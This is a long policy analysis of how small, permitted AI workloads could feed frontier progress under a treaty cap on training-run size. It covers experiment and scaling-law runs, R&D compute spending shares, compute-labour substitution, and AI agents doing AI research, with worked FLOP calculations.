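# How small, permitted AI workloads feed frontier AI progress under a limit on training-run size

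## What a limit on run size checks and what passes beneath it

A limit on run size is a proposed rule that would bar anyone from using more than a fixed amount of computation to train a single AI model. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares draft international agreements of this kind, whose strict caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Supporters hope that a worldwide cap would keep developers from building systems more capable than anyone can control.

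A limit on training-run size leaves much computing unrestricted. Much of the work that improves the largest models is done in small jobs, such as trial runs, developing new training methods, creating practice tasks for a model to learn from, and using one model to write text that teaches another. If governments paired the limit with a shared computing facility open to any job below it, the facility could end up supporting research that later goes into very large models. How much it would help those models depends on what the small jobs produce and who can use the results.

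### Training, post-training and inference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives standard definitions of the stages in developing and using a general-purpose model. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or do a task, which does not change the weights.

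For most of the past decade, progress came largely from bigger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the same report, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing legal regimes that use compute thresholds and finds that they all attach duties to training and none to inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, note that a widely used system can use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference over its lifetime than for training.

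### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens of compute. Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, explains the 6 on its methods page, *Estimation*. Passing one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active parameters count.

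Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13) gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses the same figure. The run would have exceeded a limit of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of 38. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit.

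Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A 100-billion-parameter model that writes a trillion tokens of training text for another model therefore uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a sizeable job, but a limit on training runs doesn't apply to inference of any size.

An inspector would probably prefer to calculate a run's size from the hardware, as number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% for large training runs according to Epoch AI. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, while a run-size limit restricts total FLOP. Pistillo and colleagues compare the two to a car's speed and the distance it has travelled. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods of estimating run size differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23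 estimates, so any limit is slightly imprecise. This hardly matters when the jobs of interest are a hundred times smaller than the limit.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports the compute used at each stage of training a small open model. The total was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a seventeenth of a 10^24 limit. Post-training took some 4,000 GPU-hours, 1.7% of the 235,000 used for pre-training. It used only 0.65% as many FLOP as pre-training, because the chips spent much of their time generating text step by step and waiting for one another, which kept utilisation well below 10%. A FLOP count therefore understates the chip time this kind of work takes. Post-training's share of compute also varies a lot between projects. Erben and colleagues put it at roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems in explicit steps.

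What a limit on run size checks also depends on which compute is counted. Pistillo and colleagues say that "training compute" conventionally means the final pre-training run and excludes the test runs before it. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding discarded experiments too, because these contribute more to the general advancement of the field than to any one model. That seems right for describing a model, but someone who wants to know what a public computing facility is paying for is worried about exactly that general advancement.

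### A facility under the cap

The most complete draft of a global cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22, alongside separate restrictions on research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", another scheme to block runs past a threshold.

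A limit on run size counts operations, though the fear is about what models can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, when it may be too late, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP before the run begins. MIRI concedes that FLOP tracks capability only roughly. Better data and better algorithms can produce a stronger model from less compute.

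States would want something in return for joining, and Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses as one inducement. A shared facility would be a natural way to provide it. Hypothetically, several states could pool their chips and guarantee each member time on them for any run below the limit.

Suppose the facility has 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Each peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, the whole cluster performs about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP over a year. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, the facility could host about 125 runs of the maximum size in that year, each using all the chips for just under three days. It could instead host 12,500 runs of 10^22 FLOP, at about 42 minutes each. The screen would pass every run in either case, because a rule about run size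 does not limit the total across runs. The year's total would be a little over three times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Each job here really is small, so this problem differs from evasion by splitting, in which a developer divides one forbidden run into pieces that each fall below the limit.

If the limit were 10^26, the same facility would have room for one maximum-size run a year. At 10^27, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten report, it would need eight years to reach the limit once, so screening its jobs for size would be pointless.

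The screen can't detect what a job is for. A group of hospitals might use 10^22 FLOP to train a model to read scans, while a company's researchers use the same amount to test a change to their training method that they hope to use one day in a run ten thousand times larger. An inspector reading the logs would see the number of chips, the number of hours and the total FLOP, all of which could be identical for the two jobs.

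Compute thresholds spare small runs on purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the lighter burden below the line as one of the key advantages of a threshold, and Pistillo and colleagues praise thresholds for not burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers. This reasoning is sound if the danger lies in the individual model, because a small run usually produces a weak one, but it is much less convincing if the danger lies in what researchers learn from the run.

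### When small work becomes a subsidy

A small job at the facility gives an indirect subsidy to frontier training (training at or near the largest scale of its time) only if four conditions all hold.

1. The work would not have happened otherwise. If a company would have run the same experiment on its own chips, the facility has saved it some money and the world knows nothing new. The answer depends on what else the agreement closes. The MIRI draft moves every cluster larger than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, so researchers would have fewer other places to go and more of the shared facility's work would meet this condition.
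2. Its result holds at scale. A change that speeds up the training of a tiny model may do nothing for a huge one, or make it worse. Between an experiment of 10^22 FLOP and a run of 10^26 lie four orders of magnitude, and somebody has to show that the gain survives the trip.
3. A frontier developer can obtain it. Publication makes this easy. So does releasing code or data, or hiring the person who did the work. Secrecy or exclusive ownership can prevent it.
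4. A later run uses it. Developers ignore plenty of good published work, sometimes because they already have something better and sometimes because they don't trust it.

A job counts only if it meets every condition, so the shares meeting each one multiply. If half the facility's jobs were additional, half of those gave results that hold at scale, half of those results reached a frontier developer, and half of the results that reached one were used in a run, then one job in sixteen would count, or about 780 of the 12,500. These shares are invented, and the real ones surely differ between kinds of work.

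Even with reliable numbers, the proportion of jobs that pass would be a poor measure of how much small jobs help frontier training. Once someone has found a better method, any number of later runs can use it without repeating the research. A facility with 12,499 useless jobs and one important discovery may have done more for frontier training than a facility with hundreds of modest successes.

### Who gains

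The help can go to larger runs outside the cap, or to the models that people train legally within it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model that covers both. It writes performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise f, so a given budget yields more performance (the "performance effect") and a given level of performance needs a smaller budget (the "access effect"). The paper is conceptual and makes no claim about how steep the curves are, but in its model a run-size limit caps b while f can still rise.

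This means that models trained at the limit keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a 10^24 limit would prohibit training it from scratch. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, a developer could legally train an equally capable model without any change to the treaty text. The conditions are also easier to meet under the limit, because a result from a 10^22 FLOP experiment has to hold across a factor of 100 in compute rather than 10,000, and the developer who wants to use it may be running jobs in the same building.

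The cap does not constrain runs that developers start after the agreement lapses or governments loosen it, or runs by states that never joined or that cheat. The facility's results accumulate for use in all of these runs. If the limit ended after ten years, ten years of better methods would be available at once. The cap suspends the advantage of having the most compute only while it lasts. Pilz and colleagues argue that when everyone has equal access to such advances, everyone's performance improves and the actors with the most compute keep their lead, unless performance reaches a ceiling.

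A limit on run size also reduces how much compute a better method saves per run. Suppose that 100 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each, 10^24 in total and under 1% of the facility's yearly compute, lead to a method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a tenth. On a later run that would have used 10^26 FLOP, the method saves 10^25, ten times what the experiments used. On a run at the 10^24 limit, it saves only 10^23, so it takes ten such runs to save as much compute as the experiments used. The facility has room for 125 of these runs a year, so that could still happen within weeks.

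How objectionable this is depends on what the cap is for. MIRI describes the main goal of its threshold as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. On that view, a better scan-reader or even a better chatbot at 10^24 FLOP is part of what the members agreed to, up to the point where models at the limit become dangerous themselves. Nobody knows where that point is. The help that permitted workloads give to larger runs is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the agreement exists to prevent those runs.

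## What AI developers spend on experiments, and how AI agents change its value

A developer's final training run is the one that produces the model it releases. Developers also use compute for earlier trials and for whole models they never sell. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how OpenAI and two smaller developers from China, MiniMax and Z.ai, divided their research and development (R&D) compute spending between final runs and everything else. The dollar amounts in the last two columns follow from the estimated shares.

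| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

### How Epoch AI arrived at the shares

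The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain because it rests on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would fall to 8%.

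No company reported what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu therefore took estimates of each model's training FLOP and converted them into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the Chinese companies, they assumed Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. They also assumed 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and ran 50,000 random draws from these ranges to see how much the result could vary. With values near the middle (25% and $2), a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. At the ends of the ranges, the cost is as low as $1.2 million or as high as $5.6 million.

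The estimate for OpenAI depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the model's hardware than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying 40,000–100,000 H100s by 90–165 days and by the same range of prices. Sixty thousand chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million, most of the $480 million that OpenAI spent on all its final runs.

MiniMax's share depends just as heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two, though that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu also give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Lower utilisation means each operation costs more, so the choice of range affects the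 cost estimate for any model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

These errors could change the shares by several percentage points, but they would have to be enormous for final runs to be most of OpenAI's or Z.ai's spending.

### Money, operations and size

These figures are shares of spending, but a run-size limit counts FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug them and chips sit idle in between. If final runs took 10% of the money and reached 30% utilisation, while everything else averaged 10% utilisation, final runs would account for a quarter of all operations. Experiments and other research would account for three-quarters, rather than the 90% that the spending suggests.

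Some of the remaining work is also large. Epoch AI's figure for final runs excludes "derisking runs", which are rehearsals for a final run, and models that a company trained but shelved. A failed run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore count as research spending, even though a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid it. At $2.2 million per 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI's $4.5 billion could have paid for about 2,000 runs at that limit, or 200 runs of ten times that size. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public data on AI research inputs in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and concluded that the make-up of experimental compute is unclear. People outside the companies therefore cannot tell what fraction of it a screen would allow.

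A final run can also be small. Epoch AI assumed that the additional training for OpenAI's o-series, models that reason step by step before answering, took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model. If GPT-4o took 10^25 FLOP to train, the low end of its range, 1% of that is 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit.

Although the size of individual experiments is unknown, the budgets give a sense of how much a shared facility could contribute. At $2 per chip-hour, renting all 10,000 H100s of the hypothetical facility for a year would cost $175 million. That is more than MiniMax's entire spending on R&D compute, and equal to most of Z.ai's. OpenAI's 2024 spending outside final runs could have rented 26 such facilities for a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000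 a year earlier, with the year's use split roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. On those numbers, the facility would have a little over 1% of OpenAI's research capacity. It would greatly expand the research a company like MiniMax could do, but would add little to OpenAI's as long as OpenAI kept free use of its own chips. OpenAI would lose that free use under an agreement like MIRI's draft, which moves large clusters into monitored centres.

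Denain and Wu also raise the possibility that companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, because they can borrow results from publications, rumours or the outputs of stronger models. If most of the cost of a model lies in finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from someone else can skip most of the cost. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies. Whatever the data show, a shared facility that published its results would let others skip the expensive part of development.

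### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

High spending on experiments doesn't prove that progress depends on them. Developers may run many crude experiments because chip time costs less than the researcher time needed to plan better ones. If so, a chip shortage would push researchers to plan more carefully, and they would lose little. But some ideas may be impossible to judge without testing them at large scale, and then better planning couldn't make up for a lack of chips.

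Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Here it is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from this equation:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a company short of one can make up for it with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

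Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Their second version assumes that useful experiments must grow as models do, so it replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements.

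The two versions differ because the price of the same purchases falls in one and rises in the other. Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, so that an experiment at the scale of the largest run costs five times as much. Suppose also that wages double and compute takes a growing share of the research budget. If compute is measured in operations, it became cheaper relative to people and companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do with substitutes. But compute became more expensive relative to people if it is measured in frontier-sized experiments, and companies shifted their spending towards it despite the higher price, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

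It's hard to choose between the two versions on this evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the second version, because it fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments at the same value for every company and year. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. In the first version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which changes the result from substitutes to complements, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

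The disagreement matters less for models trained under a cap than for models far above it. In a year, the facility could run 125 experiments at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, so researchers who want to improve models of that size would seldom be short of realistic tests. For a future run of 10^26 FLOP, the same compute is enough for only about one full-sized experiment. If researchers can reliably predict the large run's result from runs a thousandth of the size, it is enough for 1,250 informative experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this ability to extrapolate as a multiplier on the number of experiments, but they hold it fixed, so their estimates can't show how much it matters.

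### AI agents as research staff

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025. The same assumption would not be reasonable today. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the result and writing the next piece, often for hours with little human help. Much of agents' work in AI research consists of small experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company runs on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code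 is and doesn't translate into a real training speed-up, so the comparison between models, and between models and people, is more meaningful than the number 52.

In a second experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and let them propose hypotheses, test them and share results. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined agent time, with about $18,000 of compute. If all of that money had gone on H100s at $2 an hour, it would have bought 9,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The whole project would then have used just over 1% of a 10^24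 FLOP limit.

However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models. The second caveat matters more here, because small workloads help frontier training only if their results hold at scale.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth step on Epoch AI's five-step scale and means that the model can finish most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that step or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

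This index is a rough measure. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that AI systems may be judging AI-generated work. A 26% share of the work also doesn't mean 26% faster progress. If the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, all the work would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but the slowest human step still limits the overall pace. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

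Outside researchers have found a clearer gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and separate credit for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

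The agents handled the engineering well, repairing broken chip environments, running hundreds of experiments and using hundreds of chip-hours without human help on the research itself. Five hundred hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation would be about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP limit. But the agents lacked judgment about which experiments to run. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, then discarded them after weak tests on tiny or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised a paper's design, the agents kept the design and added caveats to the text.

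Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Developers have released newer models, and the group plans to test some of them.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Agents are already very good when a person fixes the goal and a computer can score the result, but they are unreliable when the goal is open. How much that unreliability holds back AI development depends on which kind of research drives it. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development is like that. If Anthropic is right, agents can already do much of the small-scale work that a facility would host. If progress depends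 more on choosing the right question, agents there might produce many results that are correct but not useful.

### Could progress speed up without larger runs?

Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could drive its own improvement, so they studied whether AI progress could keep accelerating while human labour and training compute stay constant. This condition also roughly describes a world with a run-size limit, where methods keep improving after training runs stop growing.

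In their model, acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, or how fast methods improve for a given growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because both growth rates are estimated at about threefold a year. The second is how much research effort grows when the AI systems doing the research become more capable. The third is how much capability grows when methods improve, which they put at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

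They then estimated the actual productivity gain per point. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, like Anthropic, think the survey overstated the effect, so even 9% is probably too high. But they also believe the gain per point is rising, so an average over more than a year may understate its current value.

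Their calculation also assumes that better methods help models of all sizes equally, though they cite evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones. If that pattern continued under a cap, models held at 10^24 FLOP would benefit less and less from the better methods researchers kept finding. The benefit would come when someone was free to train a larger model.

### Agents run on inference

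All of this research labour takes computing of its own. That computing is inference, which a run-size limit doesn't cover.

In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each processed 50 tokens per second on a model with 100 billion active parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, together they would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over a year. That is more than nine times a 10^24 limit, and an inspector checking training runs would record none of it. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, and at 5% utilisation these agents would occupy 6,000 of the facility's 10,000 H100s.

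Nobody outside the companies knows how much research computing agents use. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any developer's R&D spending goes to inference. They cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. But if it keeps growing at that rate, any estimate of research computing that leaves out agents will soon be misleading.

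An operator could refuse to host agents and keep the chips for experiments. This would have little effect on research if members could rent agents from a commercial provider to write and submit jobs. The facility's logs would then contain only the small, permitted training runs.

### What happens when research labour gets cheap

Anthropic similarly reports that writing the code and running an experiment now take its staff almost no time but still require compute, and that they have more ideas than they can pursue. As experiments take less human time, demand for the compute to run them rises.

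The formula behind Whitfill and Wu's estimates gives a rough idea of how much a tenfold increase in labour would raise the value of compute, if the two start out contributing equally to research and compute stays fixed. If they are complements with σ = 0.5, total research effort rises only 1.8 times, because experiments limit it, and an additional unit of compute adds 3.3 times as much as before. If they are substitutes with σ = 2.58, research effort rises 4.6 times and an additional unit of compute adds 1.8 times as much. In both cases the extra labour makes a grant of compute more valuable, but how much more depends on the disputed estimate of σ.

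The calculation treats an agent as equal to a researcher, but experiments by Kirgis and colleagues contradict this for open-ended work. Their agents had enough computing and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, because they ran tests that needed little computing and accepted the results. Giving such an agent more chips wouldn't improve its research much. The argument that computing is scarce is strongest for work with a clear score, where an agent can try many variations and each trial needs chip time.

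Agents can also get more experiments out of a fixed grant. If an agent rewrites an experiment to keep the chips busier and it runs twice as fast, the facility can host twice as many runs in a year. Each run still uses the same FLOP, and the run-size limit doesn't change.

Staffing used to limit how many experiments a member state could run, even when it had enough chip time. The facility's yearly $175 million of chip time would pay for about 9,700 projects the size of Anthropic's $18,000 safety experiment. If each project occupied two researchers for a week, using all that chip time would take about 400 full-time researchers, and few of the smaller member states could supply many of them. With agents doing the routine work, a few dozen people who choose problems well might be enough. Before agents, a member with a large allocation and hardly any AI researchers might have left much of its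 share idle, but now it can use the whole share and has some reason to ask for more.

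## Scaling-law experiments that plan large models from small ones

Before a very large training run, a developer has to choose the model's number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training settings. The run costs too much to repeat, so developers first train many small models and extrapolate from the results to the size they want. They do this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the small runs that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. The small runs can be thousands of times smaller than the run they help to plan.

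### Fitting the curve

The error in question is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the most widely used formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. The developer finds E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the small runs.

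Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters on a fixed budget means halving the tokens. The best split of compute increases N in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), where α and β are the fitted exponents for how loss falls with N and D. If α and β are equal, the best use of 100 times more compute is to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text.

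For a developer who always uses the best split, loss depends on compute alone. In slightly different notation, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the forecast as

L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ)

Three hypothetical runs are enough to fit this formula by hand. Suppose that models trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP reach losses of 2.90, 2.60 and 2.40. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.20, two-thirds as much. Under the formula, every tenfold increase shrinks the gap between the loss and E by the same ratio, so each one leaves two-thirds of the gap. The first drop of 0.30 was therefore a third of the starting gap, which makes that gap 0.90, E 2.00 and γ about 0.176. At 10^22 FLOP the gap is 0.40. Four more tenfold increases reduce it to 0.40 × (2/3)^4, or about 0.08, so the forecast loss at 10^26 FLOP is 2.08.

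If the third model had reached 2.41 instead of 2.40, the same steps would have put E at 2.08 and the forecast at 2.13. An error of 0.01 in one small run would have moved the forecast by more than 0.05. This is partly why developers use many more than three runs.

### How Meta planned Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes how the company chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

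1. Meta fixed a series of compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP.
2. At each budget it trained models of several sizes, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters. Within a budget, the smaller models read more text.
3. It drew a parabola through the losses at each budget. A model that is too small can't make full use of its text and one that is too large sees too little of it, so the lowest point marks the best split.
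4. It fitted a power law through the lowest points: best number of tokens = 0.29 × C^0.53.
5. It extended this line to its full budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. Its largest experiment had used one part in 3,800 of the final compute.

The published coefficients don't quite reproduce the result. With a budget of 3.8 × 10^25, they give about 10.5 trillion tokens, and reaching 16.55 trillion requires an exponent of about 0.538. Meta presumably rounded the coefficients for publication, but increasing the exponent by 0.008 raises the recommended number of tokens by nearly 60%.

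That matters less than it seems to, because the parabolas flatten as budgets grow and a moderately wrong split wastes little compute. If α and β are equal, a model k times too large or too small raises the gap above E by a factor of (k^α + k^(−α))/2. With α at 0.35, which matches the invented runs above, a split wrong by a factor of 1.6 wastes about 7% of the compute, and one wrong by a factor of 4 wastes nearly half.

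Meta chose its training data in a similar way. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture, predicted how a large model would do, and then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture as a check. The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. To assess small specialised datasets, Meta used a test that needed less compute. It finished training a half-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. Each of these tests would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

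### What a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have let through

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the 405-billion-parameter model but allowed all the scaling-law runs used to plan it, the largest of which used 1% of the limit. MIRI's draft would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, so only the very top of the series would have been monitored. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts the full training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would also have allowed the model that Meta used to test datasets.

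Meta doesn't say how many small models it trained. If it used ten compute budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with eight models at each, the whole series took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.4% of the final run. The hypothetical facility could train all of these small models in ten hours.

A developer working under the limit could also run much larger experiments than Meta did. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and DeepMind's Gopher took 5.46 × 10^23, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Both were among the largest language models of their day, and both would be permitted as experiments under the limit. A developer with test runs of up to 10^24 FLOP would need to extend the curve by a factor of 38 in compute to plan a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

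An inspector who compared jobs might well recognise a scaling-law series by its many runs of different shapes but equal size, though scientists in other fields run similar series. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the method to models that analyse particle collisions. The physicists fitted a law to runs below 10^19 FLOP and used it to predict, to within 1%, the losses of five larger models trained with up to 113 times as much compute.

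### A wrong curve and its correction

The method's early history shows how much a fit can matter. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from small experiments that developers with more compute should use most of it for larger models and much less for more text. Developers followed this advice. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens, barely more than one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Under their fit, the best model for a compute budget slightly larger than Gopher's would have 67 billion parameters and train on 1.7 trillion tokens.

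They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It performed better than Gopher with about the same compute. Gopher was more than four times the recommended size, so by the rough formula above, about half of its compute was wasted. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have permitted all the work behind this correction, including training Chinchilla.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method, such as which parameters to count and whether to adjust the training settings for each model size. These details distort the results of small models most.

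As techniques improved, developers could forecast across larger gaps in compute. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) said the company had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, but readers could not check this claim. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, registered a forecast before its largest Delphi run, which used 10^23 FLOP. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

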